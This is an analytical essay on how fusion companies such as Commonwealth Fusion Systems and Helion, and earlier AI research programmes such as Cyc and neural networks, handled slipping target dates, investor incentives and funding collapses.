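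TAE seems to need the money. In Trump Media & Technology Group's *Sara Fischer and Kevin McGurn Interview Transcript* (2026), Fischer, an Axios reporter, raised the doubts about TAE's ability to keep going and asked whether the merger was a bailout. McGurn, Trump Media's interim chief executive, denied that it was a burden on his shareholders. He predicted that the power business would make TAE profitable, though Fischer pointed out that neither company's operations were producing spare cash yet. He also said that speculation about fusion was enough for "a really positive market story in the next five to ten years", so if he is right, the shares could do well for that long before anyone knows whether the reactor works.

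### Commonwealth Fusion Systems

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, spun out of MIT in 2018, has raised far more money than any of the others. It is building a tokamak, so it can draw on half a century of public research, and it hopes to make the machine much smaller by using stronger magnets. In 2020 the company's scientists and their MIT colleagues published the physics case for the machine, called SPARC, so outsiders could check the predictions before it was built. Brueckner's early calculations got no such scrutiny because the government had classified them. In 2021 the company and MIT showed that a magnet of the new type could produce the field they needed.

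Commonwealth has still fallen behind schedule. In 2021 it was aiming for net energy from SPARC in 2025. By late 2025 the target was 2027, according to Hennick in *Funding the fusion revolution*. The date had slipped two years in four, a slip rate of 0.5. "Net energy" here means a scientific gain above 1, since SPARC will not generate electricity.

Commonwealth has so far kept the date for its first power plant, ARC, in the early 2030s despite SPARC's delay. This leaves the company less time to learn from SPARC before it builds ARC. The planners of 1976 took a similar risk with TFTR and its successor.

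Investors don't appear to mind the delay. SPARC was originally supposed to work in 2025, and in August of that year they put another $863 million into Commonwealth. On 30 July 2026 the company announced a further $1 billion (Proctor, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*). *Fusion's best-funded bet raised another $1bn* (Dina, 2026) puts the total at $4 billion and mentions a hint of a stock listing: the company's new finance chief previously took the drug company Moderna public.

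Nuno Loureiro, then the director of MIT's fusion centre, told Hennick that Commonwealth was "very serious" but that commercial fusion by the early 2030s was an "open question". MIT helped create the company, so he had little reason to criticise it.

### Record funding and a date that hardly moves

Commonwealth has benefited most from a general boom in fusion investment. Fusion companies raised $4.48 billion in the twelve months before the Fusion Industry Association's 2026 survey, 69% more than in the previous survey, according to Power Technology's *Nuclear fusion industry attracts record annual funding of $4.48bn* (2026). Marshall (2026) reports in *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public* that the association surveyed 56 companies, more than twice as many as in 2021, and that the industry supports over 16,000 workers.

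Both articles give $14.24 billion as the amount raised since 2021, but it is probably the total for all years. Marshall also writes that total investment has grown by 650% since 2021, which implies a starting point of about $1.9 billion. This is consistent with what Andrew Holland, the association's head, recalls: that private investors had put in less than $2 billion five years ago. If so, companies have raised about $12.3 billion since 2021.

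*Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (Banks, 2026) reports that about 70% of the companies still expect commercial fusion electricity by the 2030s. Most companies also named the 2030s in the association's first survey, in 2021. Their expected dates may have barely slipped, but a decade is too wide a range to show whether they have. A company whose target moved from 2030 to 2039 between the surveys would have slipped nine years in five years and could still have given the same answer both times.

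The survey also leaves out companies that have given up. A chart in Holland's *Betting on Fusion* shows the number of private fusion companies climbing from about five in 2008 to just under fifty in 2024. According to its note, the chart excludes companies that have since folded or merged, so the line can hardly go down, however many companies fail.

### Why investors reward early dates

Glen Wurden, a plasma physicist at Los Alamos, told Dumaine in 2015 that "to get funding, small companies have to promise the moon" and that people roll their eyes when a private company promises a technology in five years. His government laboratory competed with these companies for attention, which may have biased him, but the way investment returns are calculated supports his claim.

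Suppose an investor wants a return of 20% a year to make up for the risk of losing everything. A company that will be worth $10 billion in ten years is then worth about $1.6 billion today. If it needs twenty years to get there, it is worth about $260 million today. A ten-year delay cuts the value by more than four-fifths, even if the machine and the chance of success are the same.

Investors don't have to believe the date either. Holland explains that venture capital firms expect most of their investments to fail and rely on a few very large successes to pay for the rest. If a company has a 5% chance of turning $100 million into $5 billion, the average payoff is $250 million, so it makes sense to invest even though the company will probably disappoint.

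Investors' choices can favor deadlines that are too early even when every founder is honest. If fifty founders each estimate how long their work will take and investors back the ten with the shortest estimates, those ten will, on average, have guessed too low.

Companies with some cash have a different incentive. They benefit from a distant date that makes them valuable and a series of nearby milestones they can meet. General Fusion's chief executive, Greg Twinney, told the April meeting that companies with "achievable, incremental" milestones were getting valuation and capital on the stock market. Nearby milestones are useful to investors, provided they measure progress on the hardest problems. KMS met a nearby milestone in 1974 when it produced its neutrons.

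The companies reply that deadlines make engineers do useful work. Laberge told the meeting that academic life had been pleasant, but that in industry he had customers who wanted a cheap, working machine now. He prefers to build something, watch it fail and fix it, and he complained about rivals who have only PowerPoint slides. His company built LM26 in under two years, while Livermore took about fourteen to complete NIF, although NIF was a vastly larger machine. Loureiro also gave Hennick a commercial reason to hurry, since fusion has to compete with new fission reactors and geothermal power. If a fusion plant arrives late, its customers may already have bought something else.

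This is a good argument for building test machines quickly. A company could set its engineers the same deadlines without promising investors a power plant by a particular year, though it might then struggle to raise enough money to pay the engineers.

### What a collapse might do to public research

Manheimer expects the start-ups to "all collapse, with gigantic thud", and fears that they could bring down government fusion programmes too. He argues that fusion's credibility is already weak and that the companies are promising power within about a decade. An ordinary nuclear plant can take five to ten years to build, even though engineers already know how it works. He is especially scornful of Helion, which has agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion power in 2028.

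He defends the public programme but is not neutral, because he wants the Energy Department to open a new laboratory for the kind of laser fusion he prefers. If Congress won't provide new money, he would take about $350 million a year from magnetic fusion, which by his figures receives about $500 million, excluding ITER. In *Fusion* (2024), he also argued that the goal is too distant for private investors and that there is no need to hurry. He rejects the scientific consensus on climate change, so he lacks one of the main reasons for wanting fusion soon.

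The KMS case gives his fear little support. Federal spending on laser fusion kept growing after the company's promise collapsed in the mid-1970s. But KMS was one small company, and the public programme had military backing. Private fusion is now much larger. Loureiro told Hennick that the US government spends roughly as much on fusion each year as Commonwealth raised in August 2025. Companies worldwide raised about five times that amount in the year before the 2026 survey. A general collapse of private fusion would therefore remove far more money than Washington provides, even if Congress did not cut its own programme. Congress might cut it, because the Milestone Program has tied part of the public effort to eight of these companies.

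## Helion and the contract to supply Microsoft

Helion, a company in Everett, Washington, has set an earlier date for supplying electricity than almost any other fusion company, and it faces contractual penalties if it misses that date. In 2023 it agreed to supply Microsoft from a fusion plant that would start up by 2028 and reach 50 megawatts a year later. Helion had missed one target before the agreement and has missed another since. In 2026 it softened its description of what it expects to achieve, while investors valued the company at nearly three times its valuation the year before.

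### How the machine works

Helion's machine is a long tube surrounded by magnetic coils. At each end, magnetic pulses form a ring of plasma called a field-reversed configuration (FRC). Currents inside the ring create a magnetic field that holds it together, so the machine needs fewer external magnets than a tokamak. The coils fire the two rings at each other at up to 1.6 million kilometres an hour, according to Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline*. The rings collide and merge in the middle, which heats them. A strong magnetic field then squeezes the merged plasma until it passes 100 million degrees and nuclei begin to fuse.

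In the last step, which is unusual, fusion heats the plasma further, and the plasma expands and pushes back against the magnetic field around it. This changes the field, which drives a current through a coil and sends electricity back to the capacitors that powered the pulse. The whole cycle takes less than a thousandth of a second and needs no steam turbine. Helion compares the energy recovery to an electric car recharging its battery when it brakes.

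Helion ultimately wants to fuse deuterium with helium-3, a light form of helium. This reaction releases its energy in charged particles, which can push on a magnetic field, whereas fusing deuterium with tritium releases four-fifths of its energy in neutrons, which can't. But helium-3 is scarce, and the reaction needs 200 to 600 million degrees, according to Helion's *Frequently asked questions*, updated in May 2026. Polaris, Helion's seventh and latest prototype, has reached 150 million. Helion plans to make helium-3 in its own machines, partly by letting tritium decay, and to run them on mixtures that include tritium until their performance improves.

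### Why recovering 95% would help so much

In *How to make fusion electricity without ignition*, David Kirtley, Helion's chief executive, argues that a machine that recovers 95% of its input energy can make net electricity with a scientific gain (Q) below 1. The claim is arithmetically correct, and it relies on the same work by Wurzel and Hsu that gives the break-even rule for other fusion plants.

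Polaris's capacitors store about 50 megajoules. If a pulse used all of that energy without any fusion and the machine recovered 95% of it, 2.5 megajoules would be lost. If the machine also recovered 95% of the energy from fusion, fusion would have to release about 2.6 megajoules (2.5 ÷ 0.95) to replace the loss.

| Share of energy recovered | Loss from a 50 MJ pulse | Fusion energy needed to break even | Fusion energy ÷ input |
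|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 MJ | 2.6 MJ | 0.05 |
| 90% | 5 MJ | 5.6 MJ | 0.11 |
| 85% | 7.5 MJ | 8.8 MJ | 0.18 |
| 40% (a steam plant) | 30 MJ | 75 MJ | 1.5 |

At 95% energy recovery, Helion would need less than 4% of the fusion energy that a machine with a steam plant would. That advantage shrinks quickly as recovery falls, and at 90% Helion would need more than twice as much fusion energy as at 95%. If the fuel were deuterium and tritium, only a fifth of the fusion energy could push on the magnetic field, so the requirement would rise from 2.6 megajoules to about 13.

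A plant that only breaks even also has no electricity to sell. If a plant with Polaris's capacitors fired ten times a second and recovered 95% of the energy in each pulse, it would need about 7.9 megajoules of fusion energy per pulse to send 50 megawatts to the grid, not counting the power for pumps and cooling. The record shot at the National Ignition Facility released 8.6 megajoules. At one pulse a second, the plant would need about 55 megajoules per pulse. Helion reached that rate in its largest test of the electrical system, which used a simulated magnet, according to its *Why subscale systems are critical to commercial fusion deployment*.

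The 95% figure comes from a much simpler experiment. According to Helion's *Why we build*, a small magnetic system returned over 95% of its energy for more than a million pulses in 2015. Unlike a magnet, a plasma loses energy through radiation and through particles escaping to the walls. Helion cites projections of 95% for a complete machine, rather than measurements. Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, told Scientific American that direct recovery was "a real advantage for Helion", if the company could make it work.

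### The promises and the new wording

| Date of promise | What Helion promised | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Scientific gain within three years | Not among the achievements Helion lists |
| 2021 | Net electricity from Polaris in 2024 | Now "demonstrating electricity from fusion", with no year attached |
| 2023 | A plant producing electricity by 2028 | Now "initial operations" in 2028 |
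| 2023 | 50 megawatts after a one-year ramp-up | Full power in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest |

In 2023 a Helion representative declined to say whether the company had met the first target, but said that its early projections had assumed it would raise money faster (Popular Science, *Microsoft thinks this startup can deliver on nuclear fusion by 2028*). Slow fundraising is a plausible excuse for missing the first target but a poor one for missing the second, because Helion (2021) announced that 2024 target together with $500 million to finish building Polaris. In May 2026 the company still listed demonstrating any electricity from fusion among its remaining risks.

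Dropping "net electricity" was goal redefinition, because the new target is much easier. Helion measures the energy in its capacitors before and after a pulse and wants to show that fusion supplied some of the energy that returned. If the capacitors started with 50 megajoules and ended with 45, and fusion had supplied 0.1 megajoules of that 45, Polaris would have demonstrated electricity from fusion even though the capacitors lost a tenth of their energy.

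Helion says that "net" was poorly defined in the industry and "created more confusion than clarity". The term is ambiguous, since a company could count only the capacitors or the whole building, but Helion could have said which it meant. Kirtley himself defined the term in his article on ignition by comparing the electricity delivered to the grid with the electricity needed to run the plasma. Helion also says that it used "net electricity" in a 2021 headline. This understates the promise, because the announcement below the headline said that Polaris should be the first device to demonstrate net electricity and that Helion planned to do this in 2024.

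Helion had started to drop the word "net" before the deadline. When it announced the Microsoft deal in May 2023, it said that Polaris should "demonstrate the ability to produce electricity in 2024" (Helion, 2023). The company may already have expected less from Polaris, or the press office may just have worded the announcement imprecisely.

The changes to Orion, the plant for Microsoft, are more mixed. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) quotes Helion's public affairs director, Jackie Siebens, as saying that "in no universe" would the plant reach 50 megawatts in 2028. The 2023 announcement had also put full power a year after the start, so this is less of a retreat than it sounds. If full power comes in 2030, Helion will have slipped by about a year since 2023 while keeping the same goal.

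Helion removed from its website a prediction that Orion would begin producing electricity by 2028 and replaced it with the phrase "initial operations", which it did not define. Engineers could begin operating a plant for tests long before it supplied any power. The new target is vaguer, so the change is goal redefinition even if Orion produces electricity in 2028. Helion declined to comment to Neuhauser and has given no reason for the change.

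A year earlier, in July 2025, Helion had been more definite, saying it was on track to deliver electricity to Microsoft by 2028 (Helion, 2025). The subtitle of its 2023 announcement of the agreement said "begin producing electricity by 2028", but the project history in Helion's *The world's first fusion power plant* now describes the agreement as one to "begin initial operations in 2028".

The original plan allowed about four years between Polaris producing electricity and Orion starting up. That gap can now be at most two years, and Helion has begun building Orion without the result from Polaris. It is also building a new testbed called Tiny Merge, less than an eighth the size of Polaris, to study how the plasma rings form and merge. GeekWire's *Helion makes big bet on Tiny Merge fusion testbed* (2026) reports that Helion had studied this in earlier prototypes, but that new results had raised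 more questions. Small testbeds are a sensible and cheap way to answer them, but Helion is investigating the first steps of the process late, when the plant is already under construction.

### Investors and Sam Altman

Helion's valuation nearly tripled in about a year and a half after it missed its deadline for net electricity. In January 2025, just after the deadline, Helion announced $425 million of new investment at a valuation of $5.4 billion. In June 2026, Helion (2026) announced another $465 million, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, at $15.5 billion. Between the two announcements, Polaris set Helion's temperature record and became the first privately funded machine to run on deuterium and tritium.

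Neuhauser published his article about the changed wording on 8 September. A week later, Helion added $35 million to its funding round, bringing the total to $500 million (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*). The extra investors may have agreed to their terms before the article appeared, so their investment doesn't prove that they read it and were unconcerned. The valuation is also based on the sale of only about 3% of the company to the June investors, and nobody tested whether the other 97% would sell at the same price.

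In 2021 investors had set stricter conditions, offering a further $1.7 billion only if Helion reached certain milestones. By June 2026 the company had raised $1.5 billion in total, of which $1.39 billion came from its 2021, 2025 and 2026 rounds, so it can have received very little of the conditional money. It funded itself instead by selling new shares at higher prices, which didn't require it to meet the 2021 milestones.

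Helion is now seeking public money as well. EconoTimes' *Helion Seeks Up to $175 Million in Federal Chip Funding* (2026) reports that the company wants the money for semiconductors and power modules, and that the government would get a minority stake. The plan would improve Helion's fusion equipment and expand American chip supply. It could also give Helion a second mission, as power electronics has done for TAE.

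Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, put $375 million into Helion's $500 million funding round in 2021, his largest investment up to then, according to *Helion Completes $500 Million Series E Financing* (2021), a notice from Goodwin, the law firm that advised him. He had been an investor and Helion's chairman since 2015. In 2026 he left the board while OpenAI and Helion were exploring a possible partnership.

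Altman made his largest investment in Helion three years after its first target date passed. He called it "by far the most promising approach to fusion I've ever seen". He was willing to back a late project with his own money, but this doesn't show that OpenAI depends on Helion or what he would do if OpenAI missed one of its own target dates.

### What the contract can enforce

A power purchase agreement commits a customer to buy electricity from a particular plant, usually before anyone has built it. If Helion fails to deliver, its agreement with Microsoft requires it to pay financial penalties to Microsoft and to Constellation, the energy company that is to market the power. None of the promises to investors described so far carried a penalty of this kind.

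The companies have not published the terms, and Nuclear Engineering International noted in 2023 that they had disclosed neither the financial details nor the timing. Siebens later said that the contract requires Orion to "be connected to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028". GeekWire describes a stronger obligation, to have a commercial plant producing energy from fusion by 2028. If Siebens's version is complete, Helion might satisfy the 2028 clause with a plant that was connected and running tests but supplying little or no electricity. The penalties would then give Helion a reason to meet the wording of the contract first and work on supplying power afterwards.

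The size of the penalties matters too. A 50-megawatt plant running at full power all year would produce 438,000 megawatt-hours, worth about $44 million at an assumed price of $100 per megawatt-hour. That is less than a tenth of what Helion raised in 2026. Helion could pay a penalty as large as a full year's sales several times over while investors remained willing to fund it, but if they stopped, it might have no money to pay. Microsoft could also agree to a later date, as customers often do when refusing would bankrupt a supplier.

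Under the contract, delay can cost Helion money, and the engineers have a deadline that the company can't change on its own. But the contract can't help them control the plasma. Nor does it show that Microsoft expects power in 2028, because a buyer that pays for electricity only when it arrives risks little by signing. GeekWire's *Helion's next big bet is fusion power manufacturing at scale* quotes Melanie Nakagawa, Microsoft's chief sustainability officer, as saying when work began on the site in 2025 that "the path to commercial fusion is still unfolding".

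### The physicists' objections

John Slough, an experimental physicist who co-founded Helion, spent decades working on field-reversed plasmas and hired Kirtley at his small research company around 2008. He has since split with Helion. He told Scientific American that firing the rings together so fast and then compressing them would make them unstable, and that they would suffer a "catastrophic" loss of the magnetic field that holds them together before enough fusion had taken place. He also thinks the machine cannot reach the conditions needed to fuse deuterium and helium-3.

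Kirtley replies that Slough is using "dated" one-dimensional models that ignore the speed of the pulses, and that many instabilities don't have time to grow. Short pulses do help, but Helion also says that the larger plasmas it needs for higher performance are more prone to instability. It hopes to compensate by making the plasmas longer and thinner, although they can break up if they are too long.

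The plasma also has to keep its heat, and Helion says this requires confinement of hundreds of microseconds to milliseconds. One of its earlier machines reached 40 microseconds at maximum compression, according to *Retrospective of the ARPA-E ALPHA fusion program* (2019), a review of a federal research programme that helped fund Helion. Helion has since reported plasma lifetimes above a millisecond in Trenta, the prototype before Polaris. Plasma lifetime is a different measure from confinement, because a plasma can survive after losing much of its heat.

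Karl Lackner, of the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics in Germany, and his group raised a separate objection in comments published in February 2026. They were responding to a 2023 paper in which Kirtley and his colleague Richard Milroy set out the physics of burning deuterium and helium-3. The paper's projected gains depended on keeping the ions, the nuclei that fuse, much hotter than the electrons around them. The magnetic field can hold only a certain pressure, and hot electrons take up part of it without fusing and also radiate energy away. Lackner's group calculated that ordinary collisions would pass so much heat from the ions to the electrons that the requirements became "much more demanding".

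Helion answers that the ions need to stay hotter than the electrons only until the pulse ends. This is reasonable, but it makes the timing difficult. The company lists longer confinement and compression among the improvements it still needs, and a longer pulse gives the ions more time to heat the electrons.

Timothée Nicolas, a French plasma physicist, went further in another 2026 paper, concluding that a reactor like Polaris probably wouldn't release enough fusion energy to cover its losses. He told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seemed "wrong by orders of magnitude", though he admits to being on the pessimistic side about every fusion company. Helion replies that modern electronics can recover far more energy than older estimates assumed. But if Polaris released only a hundredth of the 2.6 megajoules it needs at 95% recovery, it would have to recover about 99.95% to break even.

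Measurements from Polaris could settle much of this, but Helion has published very few. It says it values peer review but keeps some data proprietary. "They don't publish, and that's a stance they take", said Carter, who finds the company hard to assess as a result. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, by contrast, published the physics case for its machine before building it. Withholding data may protect Helion's designs from competitors, but it also protects the company from criticism. Lackner's group could check the argument about hot ions only because Kirtley and Milroy had published it.

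### The Washington licences

In June 2026 the Washington State Department of Health granted Orion two licences, one to possess radioactive materials and one to release small amounts into the air. Helion (2026) called itself the first company in the world to obtain the licences needed for a fusion power plant. The department handles the licensing because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided in 2023 to regulate fusion like particle accelerators and hospital equipment, and states do most such licensing. Congress confirmed the approach in 2024.

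Orion needs this supervision because even deuterium and helium-3 produce some neutrons through side reactions, and the plant will handle tritium. Helion plans to surround the machine with concrete and other shielding, monitor the radiation, and separate the tritium from the exhaust gases for storage or reuse. Helion says any accident would generally affect only the site, because the machine holds very little fuel.

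The licences are evidence that Helion has prepared for these hazards and satisfied a regulator before starting up. Helion says they confirm that it has the necessary facilities, trained staff and safety programmes. But earthworks for the generator building had only just begun, so the department was judging plans for Orion, not its operation. Helion's experience with licensed prototypes offers some reassurance, though none of them had to supply a customer. The licences also don't depend on whether the plant can make electricity.

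Jill Wood, director of the department's radiation office, said in Helion's announcement that her staff were "grateful to partner with a world-class company like Helion". The French regulator never wrote to ITER in that tone. A friendly regulator can still be strict, and there is no sign that the department overlooked anything. Helion's safety culture would face a harder test if, late in 2028, its engineers found a fault that required them to shut Orion down and the company faced a penalty for the delay.

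## AI research during its two earlier funding collapses

AI researchers were promising human-level machines long before AGI companies existed. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky later disputed the quotation, but *Is an 'AI winter' coming?* (Kahn, 2025) reports equally bold claims from Minsky's rivals.

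The field then went through two AI winters, periods when funding collapsed and people lost interest. Most accounts date them to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993.

### The Lighthill report and the defence cuts

The early American AI laboratories depended on funding from ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. The historian Thomas Haigh explains in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) that most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, and that ARPA asked for no specific results in return.

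Machine translation lost its funding first. In 1966 an expert committee concluded that computers translated more slowly, less accurately and at greater cost than people did. The National Research Council, which had spent $20 million on the work according to Kahn, stopped funding it.

In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He supported industrial automation and research on the brain, but opposed ambitious attempts to combine them into a general science of machine intelligence. Kahn writes that the government then cut back all AI funding. Haigh, however, writes that the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh, and doubts that the report caused an international collapse.

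The American cuts had a separate cause. During the Vietnam War, Congress worried that the military had too much influence over universities and told ARPA to fund only work with a direct military use. Kahn dates this restriction to 1969 and Haigh to 1973. Kahn writes that by 1974, American funding for AI was a fraction of its 1960s level. Disappointing results made AI easier to cut, but Congress would probably have restricted ARPA even if Simon's forecast had been coming true.

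Haigh thinks the first winter is largely a myth. Membership of the main American society for AI researchers nearly tripled during the supposedly worst years, from 1,241 when Lighthill reported in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. But membership fees are low, and these figures measure interest in AI better than they measure funding. Haigh accepts that the elite laboratories may have suffered. The podcast network TWiT summarizes his view as a funding "frost" at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon while the wider field grew. Those laboratories are the better comparison for AGI companies, because they were also few, expensive and dependent on a handful of funders.

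### The boom in expert systems

Funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The best known, XCON, turned orders for DEC computers into working configurations. It started with 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1985 American companies were spending over $1 billion a year on expert systems, according to Kahn. Many of these systems ran on Lisp machines, expensive workstations designed for Lisp, the programming language AI researchers preferred.

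Governments joined in because they feared falling behind Japan. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that could reason and converse in ordinary language. The US agency, by then renamed DARPA, responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative. The initiative gave over $100 million to more than 90 university AI projects. Its total spending, including chips and supercomputers, was about $1 billion over ten years.

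At a conference in 1984, the Yale professor Drew McDermott warned that Strategic Computing might fail to produce its self-driving vehicles, Japan might give up, every start-up might close, and researchers might hurriedly rename their projects. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, concludes that most of this had happened by the end of the decade.

The market for specialized Lisp machines disappeared within a year after Sun Microsystems brought out a cheaper general-purpose workstation in 1987. Expert systems lasted longer, but customers found that they had to hire new experts to maintain the rules. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff doing this. If each cost $100,000 a year, the total was about $6 million. DEC could easily justify that if its claimed savings were right, but few other companies had a problem that large to solve.

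DARPA abandoned its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its money towards high-performance computing. According to a history of the programme quoted by Haigh, its leaders "elected simply to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet". The sponsor redefined the goal, as in American fusion in the 1990s, but this time Congress had not publicly ordered the change. Japan funded the Fifth Generation project for its full ten years, at a cost of about $400 million. When the project ended in 1992, Japanese computer makers didn't want the technology, and the government offered the software free to anyone.

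Haigh has no doubt that this second winter was real. He thinks it lasted two decades, well past the usual end date of 1993, although he notes that AI funding kept rising in South Korea.

### What companies and academics did next

Most companies that sold AI closed or moved into other businesses. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987 and its larger rival, Symbolics, in 1993. Some of the technology survived under other names. In the 1990s, programmers still automated decisions with coded rules, but they called it "business logic".

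These companies had mostly sold narrow tools and had never promised AGI, so their closure is not evidence that anyone gave up on AGI. It does show that product revenue can disappear quickly. An AGI company that has made selling products its second mission, and relies on that revenue, could lose the money for both missions at once.

University researchers were better protected. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh found no sign that established professors left AI in large numbers. But grants became scarcer, which hurt students and junior researchers. Attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained of "a retreat into specialized subproblems" and said that nobody talked about replicating all of human intelligence any more.

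Some of those subproblems proved very important. At IBM, Fred Jelinek's group had been working on speech recognition since the 1970s without trying to make the computer understand anything. Their program calculated from a large body of text how likely one word was to follow another, then used those probabilities to choose between words that sounded alike. Much of the text came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while fighting an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of five thousand words, though a mainframe needed all night for each sentence.

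IBM did not call this AI, but today's language models also learn by predicting words from large amounts of text. So researchers who had given up on general intelligence, or had never sought it, did some of the work that led towards it. It is also hard to tell what researchers wanted from the names they gave their work, because some who said "machine learning" or "pattern recognition" had lowered their ambitions, while others were avoiding the term "AI" because it put off funders.

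### Cyc

Douglas Lenat was one of the few researchers who openly kept the original aim. In 1984 he left Stanford to start Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense through rules written by hand. Lenat (1995) gives examples of what his staff entered: people have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table isn't a table. Such facts rarely appear in books because every reader already knows them. Lenat thought that a program with enough of them could understand ordinary text, learn the rest by reading, and eventually make discoveries of its own.

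| Forecast made in | What Lenat expected of Cyc | By |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Enough knowledge to learn mainly by reading | 1995 |
| 1995 | Learning on its own | 2005 |
| 2001 | As many facts as a typical person knows | 2007 |
| 2001 | Everything humanity knows | 2011 |

None of this happened. Between 1990 and 1995, the predicted date for learning by reading slipped by up to ten years, a slip rate of up to two years per calendar year.

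Cyc's first sponsor was MCC, a consortium of American technology companies formed to compete with Japan. Haigh writes that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC. That sum is almost certainly too high for Cyc alone. Lenat's 1995 article, *CYC*, puts the effort up to then at one "person-century", or 100 person-years, which would have cost perhaps $10 million to $20 million. *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) estimates $200 million and 2,000 person-years over the project's whole life, which is much easier to reconcile with the 1995 figure.

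When MCC began to fall apart in the mid-1990s, Lenat moved the project into a private company, Cycorp, which supported itself through contracts. About half came from the US government, and many of those were for military and intelligence work. After the September 2001 attacks, for instance, Cycorp built a database of terrorists and their methods. The company stayed out of debt and was owned by its employees, so no outside investor could force Lenat to stop.

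The contracts diverted some of Cycorp's work from its original goal. Lenat admitted in 2005 that perhaps half of the company's funding moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go. By that estimate, Cycorp did barely enough work on the goal to count as persisting with it.

In 2016 Lenat declared Cyc essentially done and ready for commercial use. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes one use, helping doctors at the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. This was useful, but finishing Cyc had once meant building a machine that could educate itself. Cyc had 24.5 million rules by 2017, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, and was nowhere near general intelligence. Lenat died in 2023, and the company has continued without him.

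In the early 1990s, Lenat expected Cyc to start learning mainly by reading once it had about 10 million facts. His staff eventually entered more than twice as many, but Cyc still wasn't learning mainly by reading. The obstacle was technical, and Lenat could not blame a lack of money, as the planners of American magnetic fusion could.

### Neural networks

A neural network learns from examples instead of following rules someone has written. The first famous one, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, dates from the late 1950s. In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight that training adjusts, adds up the results and switches on if the total passes a threshold.

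In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book showing how little a perceptron with a single layer of weights could do. For example, it can't learn to switch on only when exactly one of two inputs is on. For either input alone to switch it on, each weight would have to be above the threshold. The threshold could not be below zero, or the perceptron would switch on with no input. But then the two weights would add up to more than the threshold, so the perceptron would also switch on when both inputs were on.

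A second layer of weights removes this limit, but in 1969 nobody had a good way to train one. Many researchers took the book as proof that neural networks were hopeless, and American government funding for them largely ended. Geoffrey Hinton began his graduate work on neural networks at Edinburgh in 1972. "People thought I was just completely crazy," he recalls in *Neural Net Worth*, an article in Communications of the ACM.

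In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams popularized a way to train networks with several layers. Their method, backpropagation, measures the error in the network's output and works backwards through the layers, adjusting each weight according to its share of the error. A short boom followed. But training was slow and needed more data than most researchers had, while other statistical methods did well with less, and interest faded again in the 1990s. Deep Dojo's *Firsthand History of Deep Learning* quotes Yoshua Bengio, who ran a laboratory in Montreal, as saying he had to twist his students' arms to get them to work on neural networks. They were afraid that journals and conferences would reject their papers, which sometimes happened.

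Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987 because he objected to American computer scientists' work on missile defence and because the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) had offered him a fellowship. In 2004 he, Bengio and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme on how brains and machines learn (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). The programme brought scattered researchers together, and its first summer school, in 2005, had 28 participants. VentureBeat's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, and Yoshua Bengio honored with the Turing Award* puts the Canadian government's backing at $400,000.

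In 2012 Hinton and two students entered a neural network in ImageNet, a contest to identify objects in photographs, and beat their competitors by a wide margin. Most of the field soon adopted their approach.

The group could wait because doing so cost little. Its members had university jobs, which gave them teaching as a second mission, and they needed computers and a few students more than large grants. Training a leading AI model now costs far more than any university department could pay, so a team that lost its funding could not continue its research programme, even if its members kept their beliefs.

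### What an observer in 2000 could have seen

By 2000 neural networks and Cyc were both unfashionable, and IEEE Spectrum writes that both seemed to have flopped. In an interview at a 2014 conference, reported in KDnuggets' *Talking Machine* (2015), one of the three best-known neural network researchers said they had all known that their method "would be the ultimate answer". Lenat was just as sure about Cyc, so the advocates' confidence would not have helped anyone choose between the two approaches.

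From 1996, commercial cheque-processing machines used neural networks designed at Bell Labs to read handwritten digits. The task was narrow, but a bank could count the errors. Cycorp's system, Cyc, had no comparable public test. The company published little, and its papers mostly described how to put knowledge into the system and gave few examples of its output.

An observer could also have asked what was holding each method back. Neural networks needed more data and faster computers, which the internet and the chip industry were already providing for other reasons. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold in twenty years.

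People had written about a million rules for Cyc by hand in a person-century of work, according to the 1995 article. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 12 minutes per rule. Lenat later estimated that a typical person knows about 100 million facts, which would take 10,000 person-years to enter at the same speed. He was counting on Cyc to take over the work long before then, but it had already missed the 1995 target for doing so.

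By about 1992, statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in most research on language. This was another warning for Cyc, which relied on hand-written rules and whose whole plan depended on learning to read.

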